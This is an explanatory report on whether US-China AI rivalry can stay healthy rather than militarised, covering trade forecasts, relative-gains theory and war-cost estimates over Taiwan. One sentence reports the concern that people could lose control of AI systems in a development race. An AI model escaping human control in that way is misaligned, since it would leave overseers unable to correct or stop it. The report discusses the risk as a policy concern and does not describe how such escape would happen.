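# Arguments for healthy rather than militarised AI competition between the United States and China

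## What is meant by healthy competition over AI, and who argues for it?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Their companies compete to build the most capable systems and sell them abroad, both governments treat AI as a national priority, and both armed forces are building it into their weapons. Many economists, policy analysts, company heads and officials argue that both countries can benefit from competing over AI. They fear a turn towards military competition, which could end in a catastrophic war. Others argue that AI will decide who holds power in the world, so the United States must win and must back itself with military force.

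### Healthy competition

Healthy competition over AI is rivalry in research, products and adoption, under rules both sides accept, with gains the other side can also enjoy. Universities and companies ordinarily compete in these ways, for example by developing a better training method, offering a cheaper chatbot or putting AI to use in a hospital sooner than others do. The rules exclude theft and sabotage. The contest is positive-sum because both sides can gain, unlike a zero-sum contest such as poker, in which one player gains only what another loses.

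Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, give an example of a gain in one country that also benefits the other. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its AI models under open licences. The models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters (the numbers that determine how they behave) and run them on their own machines. An American hospital can run a DeepSeek model without taking anything away from a Chinese hospital that runs the same one.

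The rivalry of 2026 meets this standard only in part, and it falls short on rules. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls, laws that forbid or license the sale of certain goods abroad, to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Reuters reported in 2022 that Beijing "firmly opposes" the controls. The two governments were still arguing about them four years later, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Much of what advocates of healthy competition want the two countries to build is still missing.

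### Three meanings of "militarised"

People use "militarised" to mean three different things, and a country can do any one of them without the other two.

Healthy competition can include building AI for fighting, such as software that steers a drone or helps a commander follow a battle. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued that the United States should invest in outpacing its rivals in such uses. They also denied that AI was a strategic weapon and favoured dialogue and joint research with China. If the United States took their advice, it would have plenty of military AI, but it would not believe that its survival depended on leading the field, and it would not threaten anyone's laboratories.

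Others have in mind a government that treats an AI lead as a matter of national survival. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this view in September 2026: "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (quoted in Elgan, 2026, *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*). A government can act on this belief without weapons, through data centres, research grants and trade measures such as the 2022 export controls on chips. People who expect AI to advance much further find this belief easiest to accept. They speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most mental work as well as skilled people, and of superintelligence, which is AI far beyond people. The Trump administration, however, uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general.

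Finally, the word can refer to using or threatening force over AI itself, such as by bombing a data centre or blockading the factories that make the chips. A state with little or no AI programme could do this with missiles it bought decades ago. It might have no wish to lead in AI and only want to stop someone else from doing so.

Militarised competition here means rivalry in which states seek AI mainly for advantage in war, or use or threaten force over AI itself. The definition includes "mainly" because counting any military AI would have ruled out healthy competition years ago. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a report from Donald Trump's first term, already described both countries as investing heavily in AI for combat. Talk of survival does not by itself make competition militarised, because it expresses a belief about the stakes. But that belief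 gives a government a reason to arm and to threaten, so advocates of healthy competition spend much of their effort arguing against it.

### The argument, and where critics get off

The case for healthy competition rests on four premises:

1. AI's gains can be shared: progress in one country can leave the other better off as well.
2. A war between the United States and China would be catastrophic.
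3. Militarising the rivalry raises the danger of such a war.
4. Restraint need not be exploited: a country can hold back from militarising without handing its rival a lead that the rival will abuse.

If all four are true, both countries are better off competing under rules over research, products and adoption than turning AI into a military contest.

Few critics deny that the war would be catastrophic, but they dispute the rest of the argument. President Trump's remark in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", which Elgan also quotes, leaves little room for shared gains. Critics who want force behind the American lead deny that it raises the danger. They think a strong United States deters attack, partly because the horror of war gives the weaker side a motive to back down. On restraint, the Democratic senator Chris Coons warned that if China leapt ahead, it would strengthen its weapons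 and step up cyberattacks on American industry.

The case for healthy competition depends most on the premise about restraint. Someone can believe that AI could enrich both countries, that war would be a disaster and that an arms race makes war more likely, and still conclude that arming is the lesser evil because the other country will arm regardless. Advocates who discuss only prosperity and the horrors of war have not given this person a reason to change their mind.

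### Where the idea came from

American writers developed much of the idea around 2019, in reaction to the first Trump administration's decision to organise its foreign policy around great-power competition and the comparisons with the Cold War arms race that accompanied it. The Brookings report argued that this language would hurt the United States. If Americans count every Chinese advance as a setback, neither country has much reason to coordinate on shared problems or learn from the other's experience.

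In *Competition Without Catastrophe*, Sullivan and Campbell (2019) asked what the United States was competing for and what a plausible good outcome would be. Almost everyone in Washington had agreed to compete, but they thought nobody had settled these questions. Without an answer, they warned, competition would become an end in itself and then lead to a dangerous cycle of confrontation. They also warned against assuming that competition would transform China's political system, as Washington had once assumed engagement would. That leaves a rivalry with no definite end, which both countries have to survive. Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, later called for "managed strategic competition", a joint framework of guardrails against open conflict, in an essay excerpted by RealClearWorld as *U.S.-China, Short of War* (2021).

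Sullivan and Campbell were writing about the whole relationship. Three months later, Pascal and Hwang applied similar reasoning to AI in a commentary that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace republished. They asked what the two countries were supposed to be racing towards. Machine learning, the method behind most recent AI, has uses ranging from recognising objects in pictures to composing music, and it was far from clear to them what it would mean for a nation to "win" at it. They wanted American leadership, which they unusually defined as shaping the rules for AI, spreading its benefits across the world, and "stabilizing great-power competition that could lead to catastrophic conflict". This definition combines shared gains with the fear of war, which is less common in this literature than one would expect.

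Part of their case is out of date. They expected AI to improve existing weapons only incrementally for the foreseeable future, which made the arms-race comparison easy to dismiss. By April 2026 the American laboratory Anthropic had built Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company let American firms patch their systems before it released the model more widely. Anyone making the argument now has to apply it to a technology with obvious uses in attack.

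People have disagreed since early on about whether chip controls are compatible with healthy competition. Sullivan became President Joe Biden's national security adviser in 2021, and the Biden administration then introduced the controls. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary at the time, now publicly advocates the mixed approach. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026), she writes that the United States should outcompete China on the technology and work with it on the risks. A person can therefore want competition without catastrophe and still oppose free trade in chips. Beijing, however, sees the controls as a large part of what makes the competition unhealthy.

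### How its advocates differ

The people who now argue for healthy competition agree on less than the phrase suggests. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025), vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, calls competition to lead in AI "natural and healthy" because it drives progress, efficiency and discovery. He asks for cooperation only where a failure in one country would hurt people in the other. A self-driving car that malfunctions in Shenzhen does damage only there, but a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon endangers everyone. For dangers of the second kind, he proposes shared records of AI incidents and joint exercises in which researchers probe advanced models for misuse. He does not ask for common laws, and he thinks none of this requires trust.

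That last claim is optimistic. A tool for automated cyberattacks is a common danger when a criminal has it and a national asset when a government does, so an exercise that reveals what a model can do also reveals what its owner can do. The proposal seems easier for biological accidents than for hacking. (Castro's article ran in *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, which had its own reasons to print an American who calls the rivalry healthy. His argument is no worse for that.)

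Castro accepts that the two countries are racing and welcomes it, but Babic and Wong, who teach at the University of Hong Kong, think "race" is the wrong word. They argue that runners in a race want something only one of them can enjoy, whereas one person's use of an AI model barely reduces what is left for others, even though a company can shut foreigners out, as OpenAI did to Chinese users. They borrow an example from game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and otherwise each go home with a rabbit. Their argument shows that many people can use the same model at once. It does less to answer Bessent or Trump, who worry about power over the other country, which the two countries cannot both have.

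In a January 2025 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo argued that nobody can win an AI arms race between the two countries. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, whose title includes "No Winners, Many Losers", makes a similar argument and warns that the aggressive American approach risks setting off a conflict. The claim that nobody can win is different from the claim that both countries can gain. Both could gain even if one came out ahead, just as two phone makers can profit from a growing market that one of them leads. If nobody can win, however, restraint is much safer, because a country loses little by not racing as fast as it can.

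Brookings took a more patient route and sorted the relationship into four areas.

- In military affairs it found the greatest risk of miscalculation, and for that reason the greatest need for direct talks about limits on AI in war.
- In trade it warned against a split into American and Chinese technological spheres, which would shrink the market for companies on both sides.
- In politics it feared that each country might use AI to interfere in the other's domestic affairs, and asked for agreed boundaries.
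- In society it saw the most room for joint work, on medical diagnosis and weather modelling for example, and on the loss of jobs to automation.

According to Brookings, the American and Chinese militaries have the greatest need to talk to each other. This conflicts with a simple rule that the two countries should cooperate in commerce and compete in arms.

Some advocates worry mostly about the technology itself. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, wants the two countries to make AI safety a shared priority and drop the race for dominance. Hyams used to run the jobs site Indeed and sits on the board of a political fund that backs AI regulation. He mainly fears that people will lose control of AI systems as both countries rush to develop them, so his case for slowing down could hold even if the risk of war were small.

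### Beijing's version

Chinese officials have made "healthy competition" a stock phrase. When Xi Jinping and Trump met in May 2026, they agreed on a formula for the relationship that includes "healthy stability with competition within proper limits", in the wording of People's Daily's *China and the U.S. advance the constructive bilateral relationship of strategic stability* (2026). At the White House that September, Xi said the two countries could "help each other succeed through healthy competition" and build peace through mutual trust, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi* (2026) reports that during the same visit Xi warned against the "Thucydides trap", the idea that war tends to follow when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. These remarks are probably the clearest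 statement by anyone in power that competition can make both countries prosper and that they should avoid war. They concern the relationship as a whole, but Xi extended the idea to AI, saying both countries had a responsibility to "develop and manage" it for good, according to Ruberry's *Xi calls for ‘healthy’ competition between China and US* (2026).

The formula does not try to abolish the rivalry. Benhami (2026), in *Strategic stability, a new framework for China-U.S. relations*, a column for the state news agency Xinhua, describes the challenge as keeping competition from becoming uncontrollable, which is close to Sullivan and Campbell's view. However, the formula does not define "proper limits", and Beijing has an interest in how Washington interprets them. Xinhua's *Turning vision into action for China-U.S. constructive strategic stability* (2026) calls on the two countries to draw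 on their respective strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other". Taken literally, that would mean ending the chip controls. The warm language does not extend to Taiwan, the dispute over which the two countries might actually fight. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November, Xi asked for mutual benefit in trade and for AI that stays under human control, but also told the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

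Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race does three kinds of damage. It obscures how far each country's AI depends on talent, supply chains and published research from elsewhere, rewards speed over safety, and leads each government to read the other's precautions as hostile moves. Xiao also warns that a malfunctioning AI system can look like a deliberate attack. Because these systems act quickly, the country affected has little time to work out which it is, and where trust is low, it will assume it is under attack. Xiao proposes separating the control of risks from the competition over capabilities, beginning with small steps such as technical exchanges on safety testing. An American who writes for *China Daily* takes nearly the same position.

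Xiao is less convincing in an August 2026 column, also called *Beyond the AI race* (2026), for a think tank that *China Daily* runs. Xiao contrasts treating AI as a strategic asset, protected by export controls and alliances, with treating it as a global public good, and credits the second approach to China. The contrast has some support, since Chinese companies do give away strong open-weight models, such as the start-up Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. But it is too neat, because both governments regard AI as a strategic asset. China's national AI plan of 2017, as Brookings recounts, set the goal of becoming a global leader by 2030, and official Chinese rhetoric has promoted the fusion of military and civilian technology to wear down the American edge.

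### Nvidia and the American laboratories

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, is the best-known company head on this side of the debate, though he accepts only part of the argument. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026, he said that turning China into an enemy "likely isn't the best answer", but then called China an adversary and said he wanted the United States to win. He wanted American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other, and the two countries to agree on what not to use AI for. He also wanted to sell chips in China.

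The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, put to Huang the critics' argument that American laboratories reach dangerous abilities first because they have more computing power, which gives the country time to prepare, as happened with Mythos. On this argument, selling chips to China shortens that head start. Huang replied that China already has all the chips, energy and researchers it needs to build a model like Mythos, and that the way to prevent misuse is dialogue. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, thought this answer especially poor, and his criticism is reasonable where dialogue is concerned. A promise not to hack does little unless each country can check whether the other is keeping it, and dialogue alone doesn't give them a way to check.

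Huang has a great deal of money at stake. He has called China a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia (Axios, *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, 2025), and he said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025). His emphasis also changes with his audience. In a July 2025 interview on Chinese state television, transcribed by Geopolitechs, he spoke of "competition and cooperation". In December 2026, senators of both parties questioned him about Nvidia chips that may have reached China illegally (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), opens its policy argument with "America must win the global AI competition" and does not mention dialogue with Chinese researchers.

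American AI laboratories have reasons to argue the opposite. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how, over the two years to August 2024, the leading laboratories and their investors went from speaking of benefits for all humanity to describing AI as a zero-sum game between countries, a message that helps to mobilise government support. Babic and Wong make a similar complaint about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that export controls are essential if the United States is to win. The controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei and Huang may both believe what they say, and their interests partly overlap. Nvidia wants to sell advanced chips to China and Amodei wants those sales stopped, yet in April 2026 Nvidia was investing $10 billion in Anthropic, according to *Nvidia's Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* (The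 Star, 2026).

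## Do both countries gain when one of them advances in AI?

The United States and China can both expect to gain from using their own AI at home. The premise that AI's gains can be shared also requires each country to gain when the other's AI improves. That needs separate evidence, because a country could benefit greatly from its own AI and still lose from its rival's.

### How an advance crosses the border

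An AI advance is often an idea, and ideas spread easily. If a Chinese team publishes a cheaper way to train a model, an American team can use it the next day without the Chinese team losing it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) cites research by Sun and Trefler in its *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), which found that when some firms built cutting-edge AI into their apps, competing firms improved as well. The WTO also found that a 10% increase in trade in services that can be delivered online is associated with a 2.6% increase in citations between AI patents from different countries. But countries that trade a lot also tend to have other ties, so trade may not be what spreads the ideas.

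When one country releases an open-weight model, people in the other can use the model itself. An American company that has downloaded a Chinese model can adapt it and keep using it, even if the maker stops releasing new ones or the two governments fall out.

People who never use an AI model can still benefit from AI through lower prices. If AI lets a Chinese factory make a part with less labour, competition pushes down the price American firms pay for it.

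Researchers in the two countries also work together. According to *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, 14% of American AI papers between 1991 and 2019 had a Chinese co-author, compared with 4% for Britain, the next most common partner. In medical AI, *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* counts 1,054 joint US-Chinese papers and 670 joint US-British ones. In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues found that joint US-China AI papers had more impact than similar papers from only one of the two countries. Strong researchers probably attract foreign partners more easily, and comparing similar papers can only partly correct for that.

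Finally, a bigger market pays for more research. Training a model costs about the same whether a million people use it or a billion, so a company that can sell in both countries can afford to spend more on research than one that can sell only at home. Governments can close this channel more easily than the others, and they have already largely closed it.

### What the forecasts show

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at Harvard and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, comes closest to answering this question. It estimates how much AI would add to incomes over the next ten years. The economists started from evidence on how much AI speeds up particular tasks, worked out how much of each industry consists of such tasks, and projected how many firms would adopt AI, based on how earlier technologies spread. They then put the results into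 a model of the world economy covering 76 countries and 45 industries, in which prices, wages and trade all adjust.

On these estimates, AI adds 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year to growth in American income per head, depending mainly on how fast firms adopt it. The range for China is 0.4 to 1 point, assuming high adoption. Over ten years, the American range would make income per head about 4% to 13% higher than it would be without AI.

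Other forecasts also have both countries gaining, though by different amounts. In *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI would raise world output by between 1.3% and nearly 4% over a decade, and American output by 1.9% to 5.6%. China's gain would be near the middle among the countries and regions they studied. China is well prepared to use AI, but it relies more than rich countries do on manufacturing, which the researchers expect AI to help less than services.

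The WTO forecasts the largest gains. Its economists added an AI industry to their standard model of world trade and assumed that AI would take over some tasks from workers and make trading cheaper, for example by translating documents and speeding up customs. In the model, world output in 2040 is 12% to 13% higher than it would have been without these changes, and world trade is 34% to 37% higher. Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues (2025), who are WTO economists themselves, call these projections optimistic in *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*.

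The WTO also asked what happens to rich countries when others catch up. If poorer countries stay as far behind in digital technology as they are now, AI raises incomes by 14% in high-income countries, 11% in middle-income countries and 8% in low-income ones. If governments halve the gap in infrastructure and policy, the figures become 12%, 12% and 11%. Bacchetta and colleagues explain the rich countries' smaller gain by noting that the catch-up scenario also assumes simpler AI spreads more widely. Simpler AI does less for highly skilled workers, whom rich countries employ in larger numbers. Because the two-point drop comes at least partly from this assumption, it does not by itself show that one country's progress comes at another's expense.

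These forecasts mostly measure how much each country benefits from using AI itself. Filippucci and colleagues separately estimated how each country is affected by AI in other countries. In their model, foreign progress makes imports cheaper but also makes foreign firms harder to compete with. To see which effect is larger, they modelled a case in which one country fails to adopt AI while the rest of the world adopts it, and repeated this for each country.

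The two effects almost cancelled out. The median OECD country gained about 0.03 percentage points a year, or 0.3% after a decade. Britain, which exports a lot of financial services, and Israel, which exports information technology, lost about 0.2 points a year through weaker competitiveness. That loss was a quarter of the total gain they would have made by joining in.

A country that missed AI completely would usually end up no poorer, but competition would cancel nearly everything it gained from other countries' progress. This matters less for the United States and China because both will adopt AI. When every country adopts it, the losses from competition are small, the fastest adopters even gain a little, and everyone keeps the cheaper imports. Countries that keep up can therefore share the gains, which is a good reason to compete hard over adoption.

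The experiment also understates how much countries gain from each other's AI. If a hospital in Ohio runs a Chinese model, the calculation counts this as American adoption and credits the benefit to the United States. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) note in *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI*, a shorter account of the work, that firms need access to the leading models before they can gain much from adoption.

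The estimated sizes of the gains are less reliable than their pattern. The trade data come from 2019, before the chip controls, and the adoption figures come from 2024, when about 4% of firms in the average OECD country used AI intensively in their core business. AI has become far more capable since then, so the estimated gains are probably too low. None of the estimates applies to a world in which AI can do nearly all mental work.

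### What a split would cost

If progress in one country helps others, cutting the links between them should hurt. In *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, Góes and Bekkers (2022) estimated the size of this loss. They used votes in the United Nations General Assembly to sort the world into a Western bloc around the United States and an Eastern bloc around China, then simulated an increase in trade costs large enough to eliminate 98% of trade between the blocs. Compared with what it would otherwise have been, real income in 2040 was 1% to 8% lower in the Western regions and 8% to 12% lower in the Eastern ones.

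In ordinary trade models, a country that cuts its imports mainly loses cheap goods. Góes and Bekkers added a learning effect, in which firms pick up ideas from the parts and machines they buy, so a country that stops buying from more productive suppliers also improves more slowly. They set the strength of this effect so that the model roughly reproduced actual growth between 2004 and 2019. Learning makes a large difference for poorer countries. India, for example, loses 1% to 2% of its income in the model without it and 7% to 10% with it.

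A split limited to electronics is closer to what the two governments have begun, and it costs between 0.4% and 1.9%, much less than a broader split. Góes and Bekkers conclude that such a split might be cheap enough for governments to carry out.

In these results everyone loses from a split, as advocates of healthy competition would expect. But an American who wants to hold China back can also cite them, because the median loss is 10.5% in the Eastern bloc and 4% in the Western one. The West loses less because it gives up cheaper goods but almost no learning.

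Some of this imbalance comes from the model's assumptions. Productivity starts at its 2014 level, when Chinese suppliers had less to teach, and firms can learn only from what they buy. The model therefore leaves out other kinds of learning, such as when an American engineer reads a DeepSeek paper and copies the method. In AI, such learning is a large part of what the United States now stands to lose.

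Restrictions on AI may also do much of their damage in poor countries. When Cerutti and colleagues modelled limited access to AI hardware, data and partnerships, AI's effect on American growth became more than three times its effect on growth in low-income countries. China has its own chip designers and laboratories, while a poor country that loses access to foreign AI has few alternatives.

### Samuelson's objection

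The best-known economic argument against the idea that both countries gain comes from Paul Samuelson, a Nobel laureate who helped build the modern theory of trade. In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, Samuelson (2004) showed that a trading partner's progress in certain industries can leave a country permanently poorer, even if everyone keeps their job and trade stays free.

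Samuelson's example has two countries and two goods, which he did not name. Here they are software, which the United States exports, and electronics, which China exports. An American worker can make 2 units of software or 0.5 units of electronics. A Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of software or 0.2 units of electronics. There are 100 American workers and 1,000 Chinese workers, and everyone spends half their income on each good. Samuelson measures a country's real income by multiplying the amounts it consumes of the two goods and taking the square root.

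Without trade, the United States puts half its workers into each industry and makes 100 units of software and 25 of electronics. Its income, measured as the square root of the two quantities multiplied together, is √(100 × 25) = 50, or 0.5 per head. With free trade, each country makes only what it is relatively better at. The United States makes 200 units of software, China makes 200 of electronics, and they swap 100 for 100. American income doubles to 1.0 per head, and Chinese income doubles from 0.05 to 0.1.

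Now suppose Chinese workers become four times as productive in electronics. China makes 800 units, the price falls, and the United States gets 400 units for the same 100 units of software. Both countries' incomes double again.

Suppose instead that Chinese workers become sixteen times as productive in software, going from 0.05 units to 0.8. In both countries, making a unit of electronics now means giving up 4 units of software. Neither has a reason to trade, so the United States goes back to supplying itself, and its income falls to 0.5. No one has become less productive, but Americans have lost a customer for their software and a cheap source of electronics.

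Samuelson kept American productivity fixed throughout. With AI, that assumption is the one most worth questioning, because American firms can learn from a Chinese advance or download it. The last two rows of the table extend his example to cases where some of the Chinese software advance reaches American firms.

| What happens | American income per head | Chinese income per head |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
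| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Free trade, and China becomes 4 times as productive in electronics | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Free trade, and China becomes 16 times as productive in software | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| As in the row above, and American software productivity doubles | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| As above, but American software productivity quadruples | 2.0 | 0.2 |

In this example, if China raises its software productivity sixteenfold, the United States breaks even by doubling its own. If US productivity more than doubles, Americans are better off than before China's advance. Real economies are more complicated, but the example shows that the outcome for Americans depends on how much of a Chinese advance they can use themselves.

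AI fits Samuelson's harmful case in one respect but fits it badly in others. American companies export software and AI services, and Chinese companies are getting better at making them and often give them away, which lowers the price of what the United States sells. But AI isn't confined to one industry, so it should also improve the electronics, batteries and machinery that Americans buy from China, which is his helpful case. It also spreads faster than most of the technologies he had in mind. The United States as a whole therefore seems more likely to benefit than to be harmed, although the shareholders of an American AI laboratory might lose.

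Conversable Economist's *Evidence on the Samuelson Conjecture* (2014) describes how di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang simulated a world economy of 75 countries to test Samuelson's fear about trade with China, and found the opposite. Most countries, including the United States, gained more when China caught up fastest in the industries where it was furthest behind. China had been good at the same things as many other countries, so catching up in its weakest industries made it more different from the average, and gains from trade come from differences between countries. This is reassuring about manufacturing but perhaps less so about AI, because few countries sell advanced AI, and joining them makes China more like the United States in particular.

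Samuelson did not think his example justified protection, and warned that a democracy defending itself this way often ends up "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot". A tariff would be useless in his harmful case, since no trade remains to tax. But the example does give some support to preventing the software advance in China. American income stays at 1.0 if China never makes it, so a government that could prevent it at little expense would have an economic motive to try. Advocates of healthy competition rarely discuss this. Their best reply is that the same policy would also block the advances in the bottom two rows, and nobody can identify those beforehand.

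### Who collects the gains

Even if both countries gain, many of their people may not. In the WTO's simulations, the return on capital rises by about 14 percentage points relative to wages, because AI replaces labour and needs a lot of equipment. Real wages still rise for every group of workers, and the gap between high-skilled and low-skilled pay narrows by 3% to 4%. But the owners of capital gain most, and the WTO notes that a small number of firms and countries do most AI development. If those firms keep prices high, they will keep as profit much of the benefit that should reach foreign customers.

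Actual use of AI is uneven too. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, studied a year's data on how people in different countries use Anthropic's AI. In developing countries a small group of professionals generated virtually all the value. Use was much less concentrated in rich countries, and in many countries it is spreading. (Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so the study reveals little about how Chinese people share in AI's gains.)

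Economists often defend trade by saying that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Samuelson called the idea that this must always be true "dead wrong". Even where it is true, the winners don't have to pay the losers. A translator who loses work to a cheap Chinese model gets nothing from the American companies that save money by using it.

This matters for the rivalry because people who lose from trade can vote, and Góes and Bekkers cite research suggesting that the local damage from trade helped parties that want less of it. Healthy competition could make both countries richer and still be unpopular in both, and a government that has not compensated the losers will be tempted to blame the other country.

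### When the other side gains more

Some critics accept the economic argument that both countries gain, but still object because they care about relative gains, meaning how much a country gains compared with its rival. Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, gave the standard version of this objection in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He argued that because no world government protects states from one another, a trading partner may later become an enemy, and a more dangerous one if it has grown faster. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would make it richer if its partner would gain more.

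Grieco put this in a formula. The value of a deal to a state is

V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much it minds falling behind. If a deal gives the United States 2 and China 4, it is worth 2 − 2k to the United States. A government with a k of 0.5 accepts, and one with a k above 1 refuses.

Under the same formula, a country can prefer a loss. Suppose the median losses in Góes and Bekkers's full split, 4% in the West and 10.5% in the East, stood for the United States and China. The split would be worth −4 + 6.5k to the United States, which is positive once k passes about 0.62. An American government that cared only moderately about its relative position would therefore choose to make its own people 4% poorer. Bessent's view that national survival is at stake implies a very high k.

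One of two replies published in 1991, Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that the problem of relative gains shrinks as the number of countries grows. If the United States refuses to trade with China, China can trade with Europe, Japan and Brazil, and the United States falls behind all of them. This argument is weaker for AI than for most things, because two countries are far ahead of the rest and each mostly watches the other. It still partly applies, because other countries can buy AI from whichever of the two is willing to sell.

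In his reply, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Robert Powell asked why a state should care about the gap between its own gains and a rival's. In his model, states care only about their own wealth, but they know that a rival may use its gains to attack them. Whether they cooperate then depends on how costly it is to use force.

In a simple example loosely based on his model, the United States and China each start with 100. A deal on AI would raise the United States to 110 and China to 120, and the larger gain would give China a 60% chance of winning a war in which the winner takes everything.

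If war destroys 10% of what the two countries own, China can expect 60% of the remaining 207, or about 124, from attacking. That is better than the 120 it has in peace. The United States can expect about 83, less than the 100 it started with, so it refuses the deal, even though it has no interest in the gap itself. (It could accept the deal and then buy China off with a few of its 110, but it would need some assurance that China would not come back for more.)

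If war destroys 30%, China can expect only about 97 from attacking, so it keeps the peace. The United States accepts the deal and ends up with 110. The gains are as unequal as before, but this no longer matters because China cannot profit from using its extra wealth for conquest.

This is the best answer to the relative-gains objection, but it depends on how destructive a war would be, which economics cannot establish. In the example, the deal is safe as long as both countries expect a war to destroy more than about 13% of what they own. If a large lead in AI let one country disarm the other before it could strike back, the leader would expect to lose far less by attacking, and unequal gains would again be dangerous, as critics argue.

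## What would a US-China war cost, and does that cost keep the peace?

Unequal gains from AI are dangerous if one country could profit from attacking the other, which depends heavily on how destructive a war would be. Most estimates concern Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims and that the United States might defend. Economists have estimated the lost output, and military analysts have simulated the fighting in war games. Both find very heavy losses, even though most of the studies leave out nuclear weapons.

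### Lost output

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global GDP. That is more than the world lost in the financial crisis of 2007–09 or the Covid pandemic. Bloomberg's original estimate, which The Day reprinted in 2024 as *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, was around $10 trillion.

The economists combined three kinds of damage. Factories would run out of chips, cutting production outside China by 75% in advanced electronics and by 65% in other industries that use chips, such as cars. Trade between the United States and China would stop, and fighting would disrupt ports across East Asia. Investors would panic about as badly as they did when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

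In *War with China* (2016), RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the US military, considered mild and severe wars, both brief and long. It estimated that a severe war lasting a year would reduce China's GDP by 25% to 35% and America's by 5% to 10%.

| Scenario | China's GDP | US GDP | World GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tensions, no major crisis (Bloomberg Economics) | −0.6% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
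| Year-long blockade of Taiwan (Bloomberg Economics) | −8.9% | −3.2% | −5.3% |
| First year of a US-China war (Bloomberg Economics) | −11% | −6.6% | −9.6% |
| Severe year-long war (RAND) | −25% to −35% | −5% to −10% | – |

The two estimates for China probably differ partly because they make different assumptions about shipping. RAND expected much of the Western Pacific, which most of China's trade crosses, to become too dangerous for merchant ships. Bloomberg Economics assumed China could keep trading with America's allies, though at 50% tariffs. RAND's figures are also for the Chinese economy of 2015.

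Both estimates exclude nuclear weapons and assume the fighting stays in the region. Bloomberg Economics also assumes that neither country strikes the other's homeland, whereas RAND allows for extensive American strikes on military targets in China. The estimated American loss of 6.6% is probably too low, as Bloomberg Economics acknowledges, because it leaves out Chinese export bans on critical minerals and may understate how far AI shares would fall. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the world would lose more than 15%.

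A war could cost either country about as much of its income in one year as Filippucci and colleagues expect AI to add over ten years, though the country would recover some of that income after the war.

Much of the damage would fall on countries that had no say in starting the war. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would reduce GDP by 23% in South Korea, 14.7% in Japan and 10.9% in the European Union, and it assumes a 40% fall in Taiwan. The United States would lose a smaller share of its GDP than the world as a whole. A government that weighs only its own losses would therefore greatly underestimate the total damage.

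### Why a war over Taiwan would hurt AI everywhere

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data. The Taiwanese company TSMC earns 70% of the revenue of the world's foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Its customers include Nvidia and AMD, whose chips most American AI laboratories rely on.

China could stop these factories without bombing them, by using a blockade to keep chips from leaving the island and fuel from reaching it. Natural gas provides almost half of Taiwan's electricity, and the island reportedly stores less than two weeks' supply. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, has run war games of a blockade. According to its *Report Launch* (2025), if no fuel arrived, Taiwan would use up its coal by the ninth week and its electricity output would fall to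 20% of normal, only enough for emergency services.

People could still use existing AI models, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. But companies would struggle to add capacity or replace failed chips, and other countries could not build comparable factories for years. AI companies would also find it harder to raise money. TSMC's ten largest customers have a combined market value of $14 trillion, and investors would no longer know when those companies could get chips.

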